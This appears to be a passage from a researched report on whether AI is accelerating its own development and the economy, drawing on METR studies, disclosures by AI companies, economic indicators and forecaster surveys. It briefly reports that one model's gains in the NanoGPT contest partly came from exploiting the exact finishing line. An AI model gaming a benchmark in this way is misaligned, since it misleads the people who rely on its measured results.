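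People disagree about how much this weakness would slow a feedback loop. In AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, members of the team argue that agents can speed up narrow work with a clear score, such as making AI systems more efficient, but that this will not lead to explosive progress. They acknowledge in their paper that they don't know how much of AI development depends on open-ended research. The weakness may also be easier to fix than it looks if AI reviewers can reliably tell good research from bad, because companies could then use the reviewers' verdicts to train agents to do better research. The study could not test whether reviewers can do this, because it had no good AI-written papers for them to recognise.

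### How far a research budget goes

In July 2026, METR proposed a measure called the expenditure horizon for research where success has a clear score. An agent's horizon is the budget at which it and human researchers would achieve the same improvement. Agents tend to find the easy gains cheaply and then run out of ideas, so they are better value than people only on budgets below the horizon.

METR studied the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard as fast as possible on eight chips. Contestants had cut the time from 45 minutes to under two. METR used interviews and AI estimates of the work behind each record to calculate that a further 1% improvement takes a person about 16 hours. At $150 an hour, that is $2,400, which METR rounded to $2,500.

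Six AI models then worked on a record from March 2026, with up to $10,000 each for AI use and chips. Opus 4.8 made training about 1.5% faster in total, and its horizon was $3,300. At that budget, people would also have achieved about 1.3%, and with the full $10,000, about 4%. GPT-5.5 had a horizon of $2,300, and two older models had horizons of zero because their apparent gains were only random variation in training times.

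These horizons are small compared with the roughly $250,000 of human work that METR estimates went into the contest, so METR concludes that agents working alone had barely affected progress on it. The dollar figures depend heavily on how much a 1% improvement costs people. If it cost $1,000 instead of $2,500, Opus 4.8's horizon would fall to $120, and at $10,000 it would rise to $14,400. The contest's maintainer would have accepted only about 60% of Opus 4.8's speed-up, because some of its changes exploited the exact finishing line.

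Newer models do better on similar work. In an August experiment by the company Prime Intellect, with 153 runs on another NanoGPT task, Fable 5 closed 82% of the measured performance gap and Opus 5 closed 52–54% (Build Fast with AI, 2026). These percentages can't be converted into expenditure horizons.

The method could eventually give a clear signal, because if agents were better value than people at every budget, the two curves would never cross and there would be no horizon. Cunningham and colleagues similarly define research that AI can automate as research where AI can make improvements at least as good as people's at the same cost. But the horizon leaves out people working with AI, which is how most AI research now happens.

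### Changing staff and computing power separately

Ho and Whitfill propose experiments because the historical record can't separate the effect of extra researchers from that of extra chips. The most direct would give researchers randomly chosen computing budgets and compare how much the researchers improve AI software. Varying the number of researchers as well would separate the two effects.

For instance, a laboratory could give some teams four times the chips and others four times the staff. In the simple model above, the extra chips would multiply research effort by about 2.5 and the extra staff by about 1.6. If experiments were a strict bottleneck, the extra staff would achieve almost nothing, and a software intelligence explosion would be very unlikely. If the larger teams did much better than the predicted 1.6 by choosing their experiments more carefully, an explosion would look more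 plausible.

Nobody seems to have published such a trial. The NanoGPT contest provides slight evidence. One leading contributor told METR that "the bottleneck was ideas, not compute", and he and another contributor had each spent only $3,000–4,000 on chips across all their records. But the contest uses a tiny model, and researchers at the leading companies need methods that work at a vastly larger scale.

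Ho and Whitfill also want to test whether improvements found in small training runs carry over to large ones, and how much of the progress credited to algorithms came from better training data. Muon, an optimiser from the NanoGPT contest, spread to many larger models. But the broader evidence is less encouraging. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach and colleagues found that most efficiency gains depended on scale. They suggest that two scale-dependent changes could explain most of the progress from 2017 to 2023: the switch to transformers, and a better balance between model size and the amount of training text. However, they reached this conclusion by extrapolating from small experiments to much larger training runs.

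Ho and Whitfill do not expect experiments to settle the debate. Testing a method at the largest scale requires one of the largest training runs, which only a few companies can afford. A trial with human teams might quadruple the number of researchers, but full automation could multiply it a thousandfold. AI companies could still run smaller trials on their own staff. Chan and colleagues proposed 14 measures, including randomised comparisons of people and AI, though these comparisons take much more effort than staff surveys.

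## What AI companies report about automating their own research

Controlled trials cover a few dozen people and models that are soon out of date. AI companies have records of their whole research staff, who use new models before the public does. In 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each published some of this information. Their figures measure three different things:

- Effort, such as how long AI agents run and what they cost.
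- Work produced, such as code, experiments and finished tasks.
- Progress, meaning how much better the company's models become.

Most of the published figures measure effort and work, but self-sustaining acceleration is a claim about progress. More effort may not produce more useful work, since an agent can run all night on an experiment that nobody needed, and more work may not speed up progress if most of the extra experiments teach researchers little.

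### OpenAI's research agents

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August 2026, the company's coding agents were running for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour. Before June, the agents' total hours were below the human total. At a ratio of 3.1, a researcher's 40-hour week corresponds to 124 agent-hours, which one agent could supply by running about 18 hours a day.

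OpenAI measured how long its agents ran, but *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) described the figure as more than three days of "research output" per human workday. An hour of an agent's running time is not equivalent to an hour of a researcher's work, because the agent might write code far faster than a person could, or it might spend the hour watching a training run.

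Spending on agents is another measure of effort. The median researcher used more than $600 worth of AI a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and a researcher at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000. According to Willison's (2026) description of OpenAI's chart, the median rose from about $50 a day in April to $150 in June and roughly $600 by late August. Most of the rise came after late July, and Willison guesses that staff had just gained access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra. Research is unlikely to have become four times as fast in those few weeks. A more expensive model also raises spending for the same work.

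OpenAI's measures of work produced also rose. In August, the number of experiments per active experimenter reached its highest level since tracking began in January 2025. But OpenAI notes that its computing power had also grown significantly, which would let researchers run more experiments even without better agents.

Agents succeeded at a larger share of the tasks researchers gave them between January and July. However, over half of the successful tasks that would take a person an estimated four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. The length of an intervention matters as much as its frequency, and OpenAI gives no figure for it. A researcher who spent ten minutes correcting an agent on a six-hour task would still save nearly all of the time, while one who spent three hours would save only half.

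Besides writing code, the agents now monitor training runs and give technical help. Several teams that used to hold office hours for researchers with broken experiments saw attendance fall, and one stopped holding them. High-level planning remained a minimal share of the text the agents produced. That share may understate their influence, because a decision to abandon a project can take one sentence, while the project's code takes thousands of lines. Still, OpenAI says people set the research priorities and judge which results to pursue.

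OpenAI does not expect overall progress to keep pace with these figures. As agents take over some tasks, the ones they cannot do fill more of researchers' time, and computing power may become a tighter limit. Ho and Whitfill's simple model, in which 1% more labour adds about 0.33% to research effort, gives a rough idea of the difference:

- If an agent-workday were worth as much as a researcher's workday, agents would make total labour 4.1 times as large. Research effort would rise by about 60%.
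- If an agent-workday were worth a fifth as much, research effort would rise by about 17%.
- If computing power grew 3.3-fold in a year, the rate that Cunningham and colleagues report for the supply of AI chips, that alone would make research effort about 2.2 times as large.

OpenAI has not published how fast its computing power has grown, so the last figure is only an illustration. But it shows that extra chips could easily account for more of a speedup than agents do.

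A security restriction at OpenAI gave some evidence that the company's chips are scarce. On 7 August, OpenAI restricted work on Astra to more secure research environments because the model might have critical hacking abilities. In the following week, in the training work OpenAI analysed, staff allocated 59% less computing power to Astra-class models and 17% more to other models. The increase made up for about 85% of the fall, so researchers evidently had other experiments waiting for those chips. Some of those experiments may have been much less valuable than the Astra work, so the episode doesn't show how much faster research would go with more computing power.

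### Anthropic's figures on code and judgement

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that by May 2026, the company's AI model Claude was writing more than 80% of the code merged into its codebase, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. It also reports that the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but calls this figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the true gain in productivity.

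If Claude wrote 80% of eight times as much code, the remaining 20% would be about 1.6 times the old amount per engineer. Other software generated some of that remainder, so people may well be writing less than before. Even so, most of Claude's code must add to what engineers used to produce rather than replace it. In April, for example, Claude made over 800 fixes that greatly reduced one type of error. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to make them, but Anthropic cites them as work that otherwise would not have happened, so they didn't save four years of anyone's time.

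Kwa considers a case in which engineers spent half their time on work other than coding, and each piece of code still needs as much of that other work as before. Even if coding took no time, they could produce only twice as much code. An eightfold rise means that the other work has also become faster, or that the new code gets less of it, perhaps because the code matters less. One commenter on Kwa's post describes testing more product ideas than before but finding good ones about as often.

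In an October speech in *Import AI 477*, Clark (2026) said that Anthropic's researchers were producing almost ten times as much code as in the company's first four years. If output had kept doubling at its average rate since the start of 2025, it would have been about 15 times the level of those first four years by then. A rounded number from a speech is weak evidence of a slowdown, but one obvious possible cause is that engineers could not review code as fast as Claude produced it, as Anthropic had reported in June.

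Anthropic also polled 130 research staff in March. The median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview, then Anthropic's strongest model, as without any AI. The company expects the real gain was somewhat lower. In its review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) had strongly criticised an earlier staff survey used in the report. It found that the survey provided little evidence about risk because of its small sample, the way its questions were framed and people's difficulty in judging their own productivity. METR also thought that Anthropic had overlooked how much AI could speed up research before fully automating it.

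Two of Anthropic's experiments test research skill more directly. In the first, staff picked 129 moments when a researcher had taken a wrong turn and asked Claude models for the next step, without showing them what happened later. A separate Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged whether the model's step or the researcher's was better. It rated the best model's step higher 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026.

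Those moments favour the model because Anthropic chose ones where the researcher had made a mistake. In another 127 moments, when the researcher had chosen well, the models did better only about 20% of the time. If the two kinds of moment were equally common, the April model would do better than the researcher about 42% of the time. So AI judgement improved over those five months but probably remained worse than that of Anthropic's researchers.

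In the other experiment, Claude agents studied how well a weak model can supervise a stronger one, an open problem in AI safety. Two people spent about a week on it and closed 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's own performance and that of a strong model trained on correct answers. The agents closed 97%, using 800 hours of agent time and about $18,000 of computing power. They designed every experiment themselves, although people chose the problem and the scoring method. The agents' solution did not transfer cleanly to models as large as those Anthropic sells, a serious limitation if small experiments are supposed to speed up the development of large models.

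The best evidence about progress at Anthropic is METR's estimate that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before. The estimate covers well-specified tasks, so it leaves out much of the judgement that research needs. According to Bot Mutiny, METR thinks causes other than AI probably influenced the acceleration in late 2025.

METR found a smaller speed-up, 1.4-fold, when it included other developers' models, and it suggests two possible explanations for the difference. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make the company's recent progress look faster than it was. Or other companies may tune their models more closely to the tests, in which case Anthropic's scores could be the better guide to real ability.

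### Google DeepMind's two accounts

In October 2026, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* found no significant "end-to-end acceleration" of the company's research from AI, although AI was automating some parts of the work. Decrypt's October article on the report, *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*, adds that Google's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. The new Gemini 4 Argon model scored above the trend, which Google attributed to more computing power and organisational investment.

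AI wrote most of Google's production code, but about 88% of code changes needed a human to steer or contribute. If the other 12% were as large as the rest and took no human time, coding would become only about 14% faster. The true gain could be much bigger, because a change counts towards the 88% even if the human only wrote a one-line instruction. The steady index is therefore much better evidence that research had not accelerated than the 88% figure is.

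Seven weeks after Argon's release, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, seemed to give a different account. In a Financial Times interview published on 29 November, he described recursive self-improvement as a major factor in the company's growing capabilities, according to *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (The News International, 2026). *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (Faisal, 2026) reports that he also credited self-improvement with the faster release schedule. Google released four Gemini 4 models between 13 October and 18 November.

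The two accounts are mostly compatible. Kavukcuoglu was talking about AI that helps researchers design, tune and debug its successors and generate their training data, and he did not claim that the process runs on its own. AI can contribute a lot in this way without accelerating progress. Suppose a company's index used to rise by 10 points a year, but discoveries have become harder and the same staff and chips would now add only 7. If AI supplies the missing 3 points, it accounts for 30% of the year's progress, but the index still rises by 10 points.

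The faster releases are also consistent with the October report. The four models offer different trade-offs between speed and depth, so a company could release all of them within five weeks without improving its best model any faster.

Google's statements about Argon are harder to reconcile. In October, the company attributed the model's above-trend score to computing power and organisational investment. In a November interview, its chief gave self-improvement much of the credit for a run of models that began with Argon. Both causes could have contributed, and they may overlap. Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind advances in recursive AI self-improvement* (2026) reports that AI agents already control part of the computing power that Google uses to develop its next models. AI's contribution may also have grown since the October report. The interview included no measurements, but new index scores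 for the later models could show whether the pace has changed. The published evidence shows fast progress at Google with a lot of help from AI, but no sign yet of self-sustaining acceleration.

### Measures that could tell acceleration from a bigger budget

Most of the companies' figures would rise in any laboratory that bought more chips and gave its staff better tools.

| Measure | What it captures | A richer, busier laboratory | Self-sustaining acceleration |
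|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-workdays per human workday | Effort | Rises | Rises |
| Spending on agents per researcher | Effort | Rises | Rises |
| Code per engineer | Work produced | Rises | Rises |
| Tasks that need human help | Work produced | Fall as tools improve | Fall as tools improve |
| Useful experiments for a fixed amount of computing power | Work produced | May rise once, then level off | Probably keep rising |
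| Model progress, compared with growth in chips and staff | Progress | Speeds up only when inputs grow faster, or once after a new tool | Keeps speeding up without faster growth in inputs |

Only the last two rows differ clearly, and the companies have not published enough to fill them in. For example, OpenAI's count of experiments per researcher would be much more useful if the company also reported computing power per researcher and the share of experiments that led to an improvement.

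Even a good measure of progress has to be repeated over several periods, because better tools could double the pace once and then not raise it further. METR's estimate for Anthropic covers only one change of pace.

The companies' reports are also hard to compare because, as Tadepalli notes, each developer publishes different statistics. He adds that nobody knows whether these are the most important ones for forecasting an intelligence explosion. The most important number in his model is how fast the cost of running AI falls at a fixed level of research performance, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic reports it.

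### How reliable the companies are

AI companies have reason to exaggerate, because investors will pay more for a company if they expect its AI to build better AI. When Anthropic published its June figures, it was worth almost $1 trillion and preparing to sell shares to the public (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI announced in September that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern" on schedule, but it had defined the goal itself and relied on its own measurements.

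The companies also have reasons to play down their speed. A fast pace can trigger their own safety rules, attract regulators and show competitors what works. According to Brinsa, Anthropic was less certain in its private August report than in the public version that the speed-up was still below two. Anthropic thought its central estimate of just under two was more likely too high than too low, but still considered a figure above two plausible. The public statement was defensible, but it left out how close to two Anthropic thought the speed-up was.

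Companies have incentives to understate their progress as well as to overstate it, so readers can't correct for bias by discounting every claim. It helps more to look at how a company obtained each number. Computer logs record running time and merged code, so an auditor could check those figures fairly easily. Staff estimates and success rates leave more room for error, especially when a company's own model does the grading, as it did for Anthropic's task success rates. The figures that are easiest to trust mostly measure effort and work, which are the weakest evidence about acceleration.

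Companies can also mislead with accurate numbers by choosing which ones to publish. A laboratory that tracks a hundred statistics will usually have a few that have risen sharply. This is less of a problem when a company reports the same measure every few months, even when the results are disappointing.

Statements that go against a company's interests deserve more weight. Anthropic did not need to publish the 127 moments on which its models did badly, and OpenAI could have left out how often agents need help. Google's finding of no significant acceleration is a less clear case. It does little to impress investors, but it is also a very reassuring result for a safety report.

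Outside inspection helps, within limits. METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic for 11 weeks. They held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on test scores, computing power and staff numbers. METR took no payment, though Anthropic provided free use of its models. METR reports that Anthropic made heavy redactions to avoid helping other developers accelerate. This is believable, since any competitor would value a method that speeds up research, but the redactions leave the public relying on METR's judgement.

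Some evidence suggests that this judgement is independent. METR concluded that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR also disagreed with part of the August report, though it accepted that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low.

### Calls for mandatory disclosure

OpenAI says governments should require it and other companies to publicly track their progress towards recursive self-improvement. Kahn reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, would go further and make the companies' voluntary safety frameworks compulsory, enforced by outside auditors, government agencies and international bodies.

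Researchers have proposed suitable public metrics. A disclosure rule would be most useful if it made every company report the same ones at fixed intervals, along with the growth in its computing power and research staff. This would stop companies from picking the most flattering statistic, though they might game the required metrics. An auditor with access to the underlying records could check for that without revealing companies' research methods to competitors.

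## What economic statistics show

If AI were transforming the economy, national figures for output, productivity and income should eventually show it, regardless of what AI companies publish about themselves. But these figures arrive late and were not designed to track AI. The American national accounts have no line for it, according to Highfill and Samuels's *Early Estimates of the Impact of AI Within BEA's Industry Economic Accounts* (2026). Economists therefore look for indirect signs, and the best-known list of them predates ChatGPT.

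### Nordhaus's six tests

Nordhaus (2017), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, defined the singularity as the time when economic growth passes 20% a year. He proposed six tests of whether the United States was approaching it, using data that ended around 2015.

He points out that "the economy does not run on bits alone". Production also needs labour, energy and materials, so cheaper computing can make growth explode only if information easily replaces those inputs. The cost of a standard computation fell by an average of 53% a year from 1940 to 2014, but economic growth did not take off.

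The first test is whether the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour is above 1, so that machines can replace workers without limit. Nordhaus simulated an economy with a fixed workforce, machines that improve by 10% a year, and an elasticity of 1.25. Growth becomes extremely fast after about 70 years. By year 80, wages triple every year even though workers get a tiny share of total income, because that total is enormous. In the real data, the elasticity was so close to 1 that he could not tell whether it was above or below 1.

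Productivity growth should also rise as machines do more of the work. It peaked in the 1950s and averaged only 1.0% a year from 2000 to 2014, so this test was clearly negative. Nordhaus notes that even a positive result would be ambiguous, because many other things can raise productivity.

The third test is the share of income that goes to the owners of capital instead of workers. It had been rising by about half a percentage point a year since 2000. In the simulation, growth passes 20% a year roughly when capital's share passes 80%, which the United States would reach around 2100 at that pace. Nordhaus counted this as a positive result, but a weak one, because housing and measurement problems may explain much of the rise.

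If machines keep improving and firms keep buying them, the stock of capital, adjusted for quality, should outgrow output by a wider margin each year, raising the ratio of capital to output. Instead, the ratio fell slowly after 1960.

Information capital, such as computers and software, should also make up a growing share of the capital stock, and eventually almost all of it. Its share was rising, mainly because of software and other intellectual property, but information capital was more than a century away from dominating the stock. The share of computers and similar equipment had recently fallen.

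The sixth test is whether official figures miss some productivity. If businesses were getting much better information technology than statisticians recorded, the industries that use it would seem to become more productive for no visible reason. Nordhaus found no broad sign of this up to 2014.

He also checked whether consumers shift their spending towards whatever gets cheaper fastest, the question behind Quiggin's argument about demand for computation. Across 89 categories of American spending since 1929, they shifted slightly the other way, which slowed growth by about 0.1 percentage points a year. However, the share spent on communications and information services rose as their prices fell.

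Nordhaus concluded that the singularity was not near because only two of his six tests were positive, and those only weakly. His dates are less convincing than his tests, because extending a trend in a straight line to 2100 assumes that it will not accelerate, which is the point in dispute. One commenter in *Are we approaching the singularity?*, an online discussion of the paper, also objects that the tests use little data from a fairly short period.

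### Stanford's twelve indicators

Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* (2026) updates this approach with twelve indicators. It uses direct measures of economic impact rather than signs that would appear earlier but are more speculative. It keeps three of Nordhaus's tests: productivity growth, capital's share of income, and the share of information capital.

They dropped substitution between capital and labour because timely, consistent estimates are hard to maintain. They left out unmeasured productivity for a similar reason but hope to add it later. They dropped the capital-to-output ratio because a singularity could move it either way, so it can't count as evidence for or against one. Some kinds of capital might multiply before they raise output much, which would push the ratio up, but in a highly automated economy each machine would eventually produce more,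 which would push it down.

To rate each indicator, the researchers fit a trend to data that usually run from 1997 to 2019. They then simulate how much the indicator might have varied if its trend had stayed at the 2010 level. A reading above the 95th percentile of the simulations is strong evidence of transformation, one between the 80th and 95th percentiles is mild evidence, and one at or below the 20th percentile is evidence against it. Anything else is neutral.

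| Indicator | Why explosive growth would raise it | Rating on 1 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Output growth | The number of workers no longer limits production | Neutral |
| Total factor productivity growth (output growth that extra labour and capital do not explain) | Technology improves faster | Neutral |
| Labour productivity growth | Machines produce more for each hour people work | Neutral |
| Ten-year real interest rate | Capital earns more, and people who expect to be richer save less | Mild |
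| Capital's share of income | Machines replace workers | Strong |
| Capital's share along the electronics supply chain | Machines build more of the machines | Neutral |
| The highest such share in any industry | Some industry comes close to needing no workers | Neutral |
| Information-processing equipment as a share of business equipment | Firms buy more computers than other machines | Mild |
| Software as a share of software and research assets | Software becomes more important | Mild |
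| Software and research as a share of business assets | Ideas and code become more important | Strong |
| Growth in primary energy consumption | More machines need more energy | Neutral |
| Growth in electricity generation | Data centres and factories need power | Mild |

The researchers report "no decisive evidence of transformation at present". However, six of the twelve ratings are mild or strong, and none is contradictory. If nothing had changed since 2010, chance alone should produce only two or three mild or strong ratings.

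However, both strong ratings reflect old trends. Capital's share and the share of software and research were already rising before generative AI, and they kept rising. Because the comparison is with 2010, an indicator that gains half a percentage point a year would be eight points higher by 2026 without speeding up. The researchers chose this method deliberately because they count a persistent trend as evidence too. Such a trend is reasonable evidence that income is gradually shifting towards capital, but it does little to show acceleration.

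The ratings can also change with little new information. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab rated the interest rate as neutral in June and mild in July, with the same explanatory note both times.

The supply-chain indicators are the most relevant to a physical feedback loop. Suppose a $1,000 server contains $500 of parts, and the company that assembles it pays $200 in wages and $300 to the owners of its capital. If half the cost of the parts also goes to owners of capital, they receive $550 of the $1,000 in total, a share of 55%. At a share of 100%, machines would be making machines with no human labour anywhere in the supply chain. The share for electronics is flat or slightly falling, so the boom in AI chips has not yet brought the industry noticeably closer to full automation.

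### Growth from building AI

Building a data centre adds to output even if nobody ever finds a good use for it. Using AI adds to output only when people produce more with it. For growth to sustain itself, the gains from using AI eventually have to pay for further investment.

By mid-2026, American companies were investing about $400 billion a year in computing equipment, nearly three times as much as in 2023, according to Epoch AI's *The Nvidia-sized hole in US GDP statistics* (2026). Axios (2026) puts the US economy at $30 trillion, so the increase since 2023 equals almost 0.9% of output, or roughly 0.3 percentage points of growth a year.

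Most of that gain is not counted in gross domestic product (GDP), the standard measure of output, because GDP excludes imports. Net imports of computing equipment rose almost exactly as fast as investment in it. In addition, investment adds to growth only while it is rising. If companies kept spending $400 billion every year, that spending would add nothing to growth, and if they cut back, growth would be lower.

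The Harvard economist Jason Furman calculated that information-processing equipment and software accounted for 92% of American growth in the first half of 2025, and that growth without them would have been 0.1% a year (Slashdot's *Without Data Centers, GDP Growth Was 0.1%*). These well-known figures are misleading because they count the investment without subtracting the imports that came with it. Soto, Thieu and Allen's *The AI Buildout and the Economy* (2026), a Federal Reserve note that does subtract imports, finds that AI-related spending still contributed meaningfully to growth through early 2026, though the amount varied a lot between quarters.

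In the second quarter of 2026, GDP grew at an annual rate of 1.5%. Consumer spending and private investment together grew at 3.9%, according to Zacks (2026). Imports of equipment probably explain part of the gap. Neither rate looks like the start of explosive growth.

### Growth from using AI

American productivity has improved. A blog post, *U.S. Productivity is Rising, but AI Doesn't Seem the Reason* (2026), cites a Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco report that found output had grown by about 2.5% a year for three years while employment growth slowed to near zero.

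Most of the improvement in productivity seems to have causes older than generative AI. Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) judge in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* that AI's effect on overall productivity was still small in mid-2026. Soto and his co-authors sorted industries by how much of their work AI could do. Productivity grew faster in the most exposed group, which includes finance, information and professional services, but the differences between the groups had been fairly consistent over time. If AI were causing the faster growth, those differences should have been widening.

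One reason for the small effect is that many firms barely use AI. About a quarter of American businesses use it, according to Census Bureau figures that Fortune reported in December 2026. Allen's *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (2026) put the share at about 18% at the end of 2025. Older figures of around 10% are not comparable, because the Census Bureau broadened its question in late 2025, as TechInformed explains. Joining the two series would make the change in wording look like a near doubling of adoption.

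Counting the firms that use AI also hides how intensively they use it. Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues' *AI, Productivity, and Work* (2026), a survey of executives, found that adoption was widespread but shallow, and that measured gains were smaller than executives perceived. METR's first trial found the same kind of gap among programmers.

If the firms that use AI produce a quarter of all output and become 4% more productive over two years, productivity across the whole economy rises by only 1%, or half a percentage point a year. That would be a major success for a new technology, but ordinary variation in productivity growth could easily hide it.

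Effects on jobs are also small and mixed so far. Carollo and colleagues find some evidence that AI has affected early-career workers and a few narrow occupations. Soto and colleagues cite early research suggesting that employers are hiring fewer young workers rather than laying more of them off. They call the overall pattern a "buildout phase". They would expect a broader change to show up as a widening productivity gap between AI-exposed and unexposed industries, or as a clear link between AI investment and productivity.

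### What happened with electricity and computers

The usual reply to weak statistics is that important technologies take a long time to raise productivity. American factories began adopting electric motors in the late 19th century but did not complete the transition until the 1940s, according to Senate testimony by Rinehart (2026). At first, many owners just replaced a steam engine with one large electric motor. The big gains came after they rearranged factories around many small motors.

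Computers followed a similar path. SemiAnalysis' *AI Dark Output* cites economist Robert Solow's 1987 remark that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. From about 1995, American productivity growth roughly doubled for a decade, to around 3% a year.

Productivity can look worse just before it improves. If a company spends a year redesigning its work around AI, the wages count as a cost, but official figures mostly leave out the value of the new methods. Soto and colleagues expect such unrecorded investment to make AI's effect hard to measure.

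This history is a good reason not to treat today's statistics as proof that AI will have little effect. It gives less support to the view that an economic explosion will come within a few years. If AI follows the path of electricity, its benefits will take decades to spread, as expected under ordinary rapid progress. Even after the delay, neither electricity nor computers raised economic growth to anywhere near 20% or 30% a year. Anyone who expects a fast explosion therefore has to argue that AI will shorten the delay, for instance because AI agents can redesign a company's work themselves. The statistics of 2026 do not show this happening yet.

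### Output that official figures leave out

Another objection is that official figures omit gains that already exist. The clearest case involves Nvidia, which designs chips in the United States but has other companies make them abroad. In Epoch AI's example, Nvidia pays foreign contractors $10,000 to make a chip and sells it to a foreign server maker for $40,000. An American data centre then buys it, as part of a server, for $50,000.

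Nvidia adds $30,000 of value in the United States to a chip imported for $50,000. The national accounts record $50,000 of American investment and $50,000 of imports, which cancel out. They record no export for Nvidia's contribution, because the chip never left the country and no foreign company bought the design. The Bureau of Economic Analysis, which compiles the accounts, told Epoch AI that customs records miss such sales.

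Epoch AI estimates that this omission has lowered measured growth by about 0.3 percentage points over the past year. If Nvidia's profits keep growing exponentially, the gap could approach two percentage points by the end of 2028. This is a surprisingly large error for one company to cause. But correcting it would mostly add to the growth from building AI rather than using it, since the missing value comes from selling chips to data centres.

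The missing profits do appear in gross domestic income, which adds up wages, profits and taxes instead of spending. In theory it should equal GDP, but in early 2026 it was 0.9% lower. The income figures therefore show no sign of a hidden boom either, although they have their own errors, partly because people do not report all their income to the tax authorities.

In 2025, Goldman Sachs economists calculated that AI had added $160 billion to American output since the launch of ChatGPT and that official figures had missed most of it (Fortune, 2025). Even the full $160 billion, spread over almost three years, is only about 0.2 percentage points of growth a year.

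Household use is harder to count. If someone uses a free chatbot to draft a contract instead of paying a lawyer $500, they still get a contract, but GDP falls by $500 unless the money goes to something else. SemiAnalysis calls AI's unmeasured production "dark output" and thinks it could become most economic activity. Nordhaus's sixth test would not detect this kind of gain, because it measures improvements in business inputs.

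Marginal Revolution's *AI in gdp* (2026) reports an estimate by the economists Anton Korinek and Patrick McKelvey that the American AI sector produced about $250 billion of output in 2025, and that its quality-adjusted production was growing by about 2,600% a year. Better algorithms contributed most to this growth, ahead of more efficient chips and more data centres.

Valuing extra AI work at its old, much higher price overstates how much it adds to national growth, because people use much of that work for things they would never have paid the old price for. By this method, a sector that makes up 0.8% of the economy and grows 27-fold adds more than 20 points to growth. But at 2025 prices, everything the sector produced was worth $250 billion, so the increase cannot have been worth more than that.

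Official statisticians average the two kinds of valuation, so the choice would matter a great deal if AI work were mostly a final product. But much of it is an input to other companies' work. Nordhaus points out that if statisticians underestimate how fast an input improves, the missing gains should show up as higher productivity in the final products made with it.

### How large an error would be needed

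Growth could already be explosive only if the official statistics were wrong by far more than any of these corrections. If the economy were growing by 30% a year while official figures showed 2.5%, the error would be 27.5 percentage points.

| Possible error | Effect on annual growth (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Goldman Sachs's $160 billion, 2022–2025, if official figures had missed all of it | About 0.2 |
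| Nvidia's missing value, past year | About 0.3 |
| The AI sector's entire output in 2025, if official figures had missed all of it | About 0.8 |
| Nvidia's missing value by late 2028, if its growth continues | Almost 2 |
| Error needed to hide 30% growth | About 27.5 |

In a $30 trillion economy, an error of 27.5 points in measured annual growth would leave more than $8 trillion of output unrecorded in the first year, or about $24,000 per American. After three years, the economy would have grown by about 120%, but official figures would show growth of 8% and miss half of annual output. Free chatbots may be worth much more than people pay for them, but it is hard to believe they are worth that much when housing, food and care have not become abundant.

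A measurement error must also keep growing as a share of output to hide an acceleration. If statisticians missed 10% of output every year, the growth rate they reported would still be correct.

Much smaller changes could escape notice. If true growth had risen from 2.5% to 3.5%, the errors above could together hide most of the difference. A software intelligence explosion could also begin inside a few companies long before it affected national output. Suppose flat productivity figures in 2026 were 95% likely under ordinary rapid progress and 85% likely in the first year or two of a self-sustaining acceleration. Someone who gave acceleration a 20% chance before seeing the figures should then lower that estimate only to about 18%.

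## Surveys, forecasts and market prices

Economic statistics record what has already happened, while surveys and market prices show what people expect. If economists, AI researchers or investors saw an acceleration coming, their answers or trades might reveal it before official figures did. But they could all be wrong, since most of them follow the same news about AI.

### What economists and AI experts expect

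*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, reports forecasts collected between October 2025 and February 2026. The respondents were 69 economists, 52 AI experts (about half from AI companies and half from policy institutes), 38 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions), and 401 members of the public. The survey was unusually thorough, taking eight hours on average.

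Respondents forecast the American economy twice, first according to everything they believed and then assuming that AI would reach a given level by 2030:

- Slow progress: AI can do half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person a day.
- Moderate progress: AI can do almost all such jobs that take five days, and robots wash dishes as fast as people.
- Rapid progress: AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks and can finish years of research in months or even days.

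On average, economists gave these scenarios probabilities of 39%, 47% and 14%. The table shows each group's median forecasts.

| Group | Annual growth, 2045–2049 | The same, if AI progress is rapid | Adults working or seeking work in 2050, if AI progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.5% | 55% |
| AI experts | 3.0% | 5.3% | 54% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 4.0% | 55% |
| General public | 2.8% | 4.5% | 58% |

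The rapid scenario includes much of what singularity forecasters predict for AI itself, but the median economist expects it to produce slower growth than the average of about 4% a year that the United States had from 1951 to 1973. AI experts expect faster growth, but they typically gave only a 10% chance that it would exceed 9.3% a year, a rate still far short of explosive growth. Every group expects more than half of adults to be in the labour force in 2050, compared with 62% now. Few respondents therefore foresee post-scarcity by then.

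Economists most often justified their modest forecasts by noting that electricity, cars and personal computers took decades to raise productivity. They also mentioned ageing populations, trade wars and shortages of energy and chips. Karger and colleagues found that experts disagreed mainly about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less about how soon it would arrive. A new AI system that breaks every record might therefore lead few economists to change their growth forecasts.

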